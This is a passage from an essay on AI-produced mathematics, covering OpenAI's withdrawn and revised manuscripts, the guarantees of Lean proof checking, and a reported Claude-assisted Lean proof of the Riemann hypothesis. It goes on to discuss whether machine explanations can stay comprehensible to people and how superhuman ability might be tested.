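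A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. A sign error in one had invalidated an argument that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

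About 42% of the main results came with computer-checked proofs in Lean. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

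A proof in ordinary prose is much harder to check than a factorization. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research problems set by mathematicians, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Experts eventually accepted about five of the ten answers, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). AI can also help with the checking. Liu and his collaborators built OSVerify, in which one AI agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real. They report that it found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they tried, though the main conclusions survived.

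Some manuscripts are hard to follow, but the cause may be bad writing rather than difficult ideas. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to search 38 of the most prominent families for new mathematical devices. The search found several with no known precedent, many established methods in new settings, and no new foundational theory. Xie didn't verify the proofs, but reports using one lemma to extend a result about the size of circuits. If the extension is correct, at least one of the model's ideas is useful outside the proof it came from. An earlier OpenAI result, from August, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Scientific American quotes Andreas Thom, a co-author of the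 2019 paper, who called the OpenAI result "creative and at the same time elementary".

### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A proof that passes them all is about as certain as anything in mathematics.

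When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement certainly follows from the axioms used. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) warns that a proof may rely on extra axioms or shortcuts, which a reader can look for, and that the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. For instance, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they had in mind. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, every prime number between 24 and 28 is a perfect square, because there are no primes in that range. Mathematicians have disputed whether the formal statement in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, accurately expresses the informal one.

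There is much less doubt about the most famous machine-checked proof so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already published a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that the proved statement matched the library's version, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Two independent checking programs also accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

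### Knowing that it is true, and knowing why

The proof ran to about 17 million lines of code. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Even its human author, Alpöge, did not. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he intended to do his best to understand the argument and explain it.

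In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the mathematician William Thurston argued that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and that proofs matter mostly because they contribute to it. He discussed the four-colour theorem, under which any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a large number of cases, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought few of them doubted the theorem, but they wanted to know why it was true.

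Thurston had seen something similar happen without computers. As a young man he proved so many theorems about structures called foliations that other mathematicians abandoned the field, though plenty remained to discover. He came to think he had given them results when they needed ways of thinking. He later spent much more time building up the background others needed to follow his work.

A 17-million-line file is only a start by Thurston's standard, but explanations followed quickly. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*. At 30 seconds a line, the original would take about 70 working years to read and the shorter version about four months. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page account, still incomplete, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy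 hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Olga Holtz of Berkeley posted a six-page note, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", on 2 December, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

The length of a machine's first proof is a poor guide to whether people can understand it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for a theorem that mathematicians had proved and understood in the 1990s. The Riemann proof may not contain a deeply alien idea either. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who stresses that he isn't a mathematician, writes that as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new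 connection between existing fields.

### Are a machine's explanations bound to fail?

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the proposal to limit AI to human abilities, argues in "Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence" (2019) that advanced AI systems won't be able to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people won't understand some of the accurate explanations. A complete explanation may be too long or complicated for anyone to follow, and simplifying it means leaving things out.

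Suppose a bank's AI refuses someone a loan after weighing 5,000 facts about them. The explanation "Your income is too low" is clear but incomplete, and the applicant would learn almost nothing from a full list of the facts and their weights.

People also have trouble explaining their thinking and checking one another's. A doctor who recognizes a disease at a glance can't list everything that influenced the judgment, and nobody explains a decision by describing the brain's 86 billion neurons. Even experts can't always follow each other's work. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked specialists in computer-checked proof to verify a proof of his. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure the proof was right.

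An incomplete explanation can still be useful, and people can test it. If low income was the reason the bank's AI rejected an application, the AI should approve the same application with a higher income. If it still rejects the application, the explanation was wrong or left out something important.

Some decisions may have no short explanation because they depend on thousands of small weights with no pattern among them. A superintelligence couldn't find a short explanation for these decisions either, so the difficulty wouldn't be due to a weakness specific to human minds.

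Yampolskiy's claim goes beyond the ordinary gap between experts and laypeople in one respect. A patient who can't follow a doctor can ask another doctor or, in principle, go to medical school. If a machine's reasons were beyond every human expert, people could get a second opinion only from another machine. His argument shows that people will likely meet explanations too long to follow, but it doesn't establish that some ideas are impossible for anyone to learn.

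### Evidence for each limit

The unaided limit is the easiest to test. Researchers could give a machine a version of Halford's experiment that uses unfamiliar relations among more and more variables. Halford's participants did no better than chance with five variables. A machine whose accuracy stayed level up to 14 would be relating far more variables than any person has been shown to manage. If each question had two possible answers, a machine that guessed would get 20 in a row right less than once in a million attempts, as in the graph test.

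The researchers would have to stop the machine from writing out intermediate steps or running a program, since a spreadsheet can do the necessary subtractions. They would also have to make sure that the answer couldn't be worked out from only some of the variables. For example, knowing the positions of 13 out of 14 switches doesn't help someone work out whether an odd number of the 14 are on. That rule is too simple for a good test, but a good test would need the same property.

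Testing the aided limit requires strong human opponents. Independent judges could choose a question that nobody can answer yet but that experiments could soon settle, such as how cells respond to untried combinations of 14 drugs. The machine and a well-funded team with the best software would both submit predictions before the experiments began. If the machine's lead grew as more drugs interacted, and the team couldn't close the gap with more time, that would be good evidence that the machine had passed the aided limit.

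The Riemann hypothesis is an impressive but uncontrolled test of this kind. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years, with steadily better tools. But Alpöge chose the approach that Claude developed, so the proof isn't the work of a machine alone. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians are also still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, humans can prove the theorem without AI.

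The best evidence for the limit of understanding would be a concept that works but that nobody manages to learn. Researchers would first have to show that the machine uses the concept, for instance by removing it and finding that the machine's predictions get worse. Good teachers would then try to teach it in several ways and test their students on new problems. If the same teachers succeeded with other concepts from the same machine, poor teaching would be a less likely explanation for the failure. Concepts that another machine could learn but people couldn't would be especially interesting. The AlphaZero study kept only concepts that another program could learn, so it could have found some of these, but its four grandmasters had just a few puzzles each.

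All of this depends on people being able to check some of what the machine does. If they couldn't make sense of any of it, they might not recognize it as thought, as Davidson argued.

### Why failed lessons can't settle it

One student who learns a concept proves that people can learn it, but no number of failures proves that they can't. If one person in 1,000 could grasp an idea, a trial with 100 randomly chosen students would miss all such people about 90% of the time (0.999^100). With 3,000 students the chance falls to about 5%, but the trial would still have tested only the explanations that the teachers tried, and someone might soon find a better one. In the five days after Alpöge's announcement, a proof that nobody could have read in a lifetime was shortened to one that a specialist could read in a few months.

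Repeated failure can still be good evidence that something is beyond human ability. Physiologists are confident that nobody will ever run a mile in two minutes, both because nobody has and because they know roughly how much power human muscles can produce. Nobody has a comparable theory of how brains form concepts. With one, researchers might be able to predict which ideas people would fail to learn, and each failure would then be much stronger evidence of a limit on human cognition.

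### Tests above human level

Each of these tests covers one ability. Genewein and colleagues point out that tests of general ability above human level are hard to build. People usually write the questions and need to know the answers, so most tests have a ceiling, such as 100% on the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues. OpenAI says it gave its model thousands of mathematical problems partly because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy.

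Unsolved problems avoid that ceiling, but they make scores hard to interpret. If each of OpenAI's 372 families settled one of the roughly 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9%. Nobody knows how good that score is, because some of the other problems may have no solution that any mind could find. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would at least let other people and machines attempt them.

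People could also measure superhuman capability by having machines compete with each other. Chess ratings depend only on the results of games, and a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against them. The best programs are rated hundreds of points above any human, and people can measure differences between them without understanding their moves. This works because the rules of chess determine who won. There are no such rules for deciding which of two machines has the better plan for reducing poverty, and human judges might prefer the more persuasive plan to the better one.
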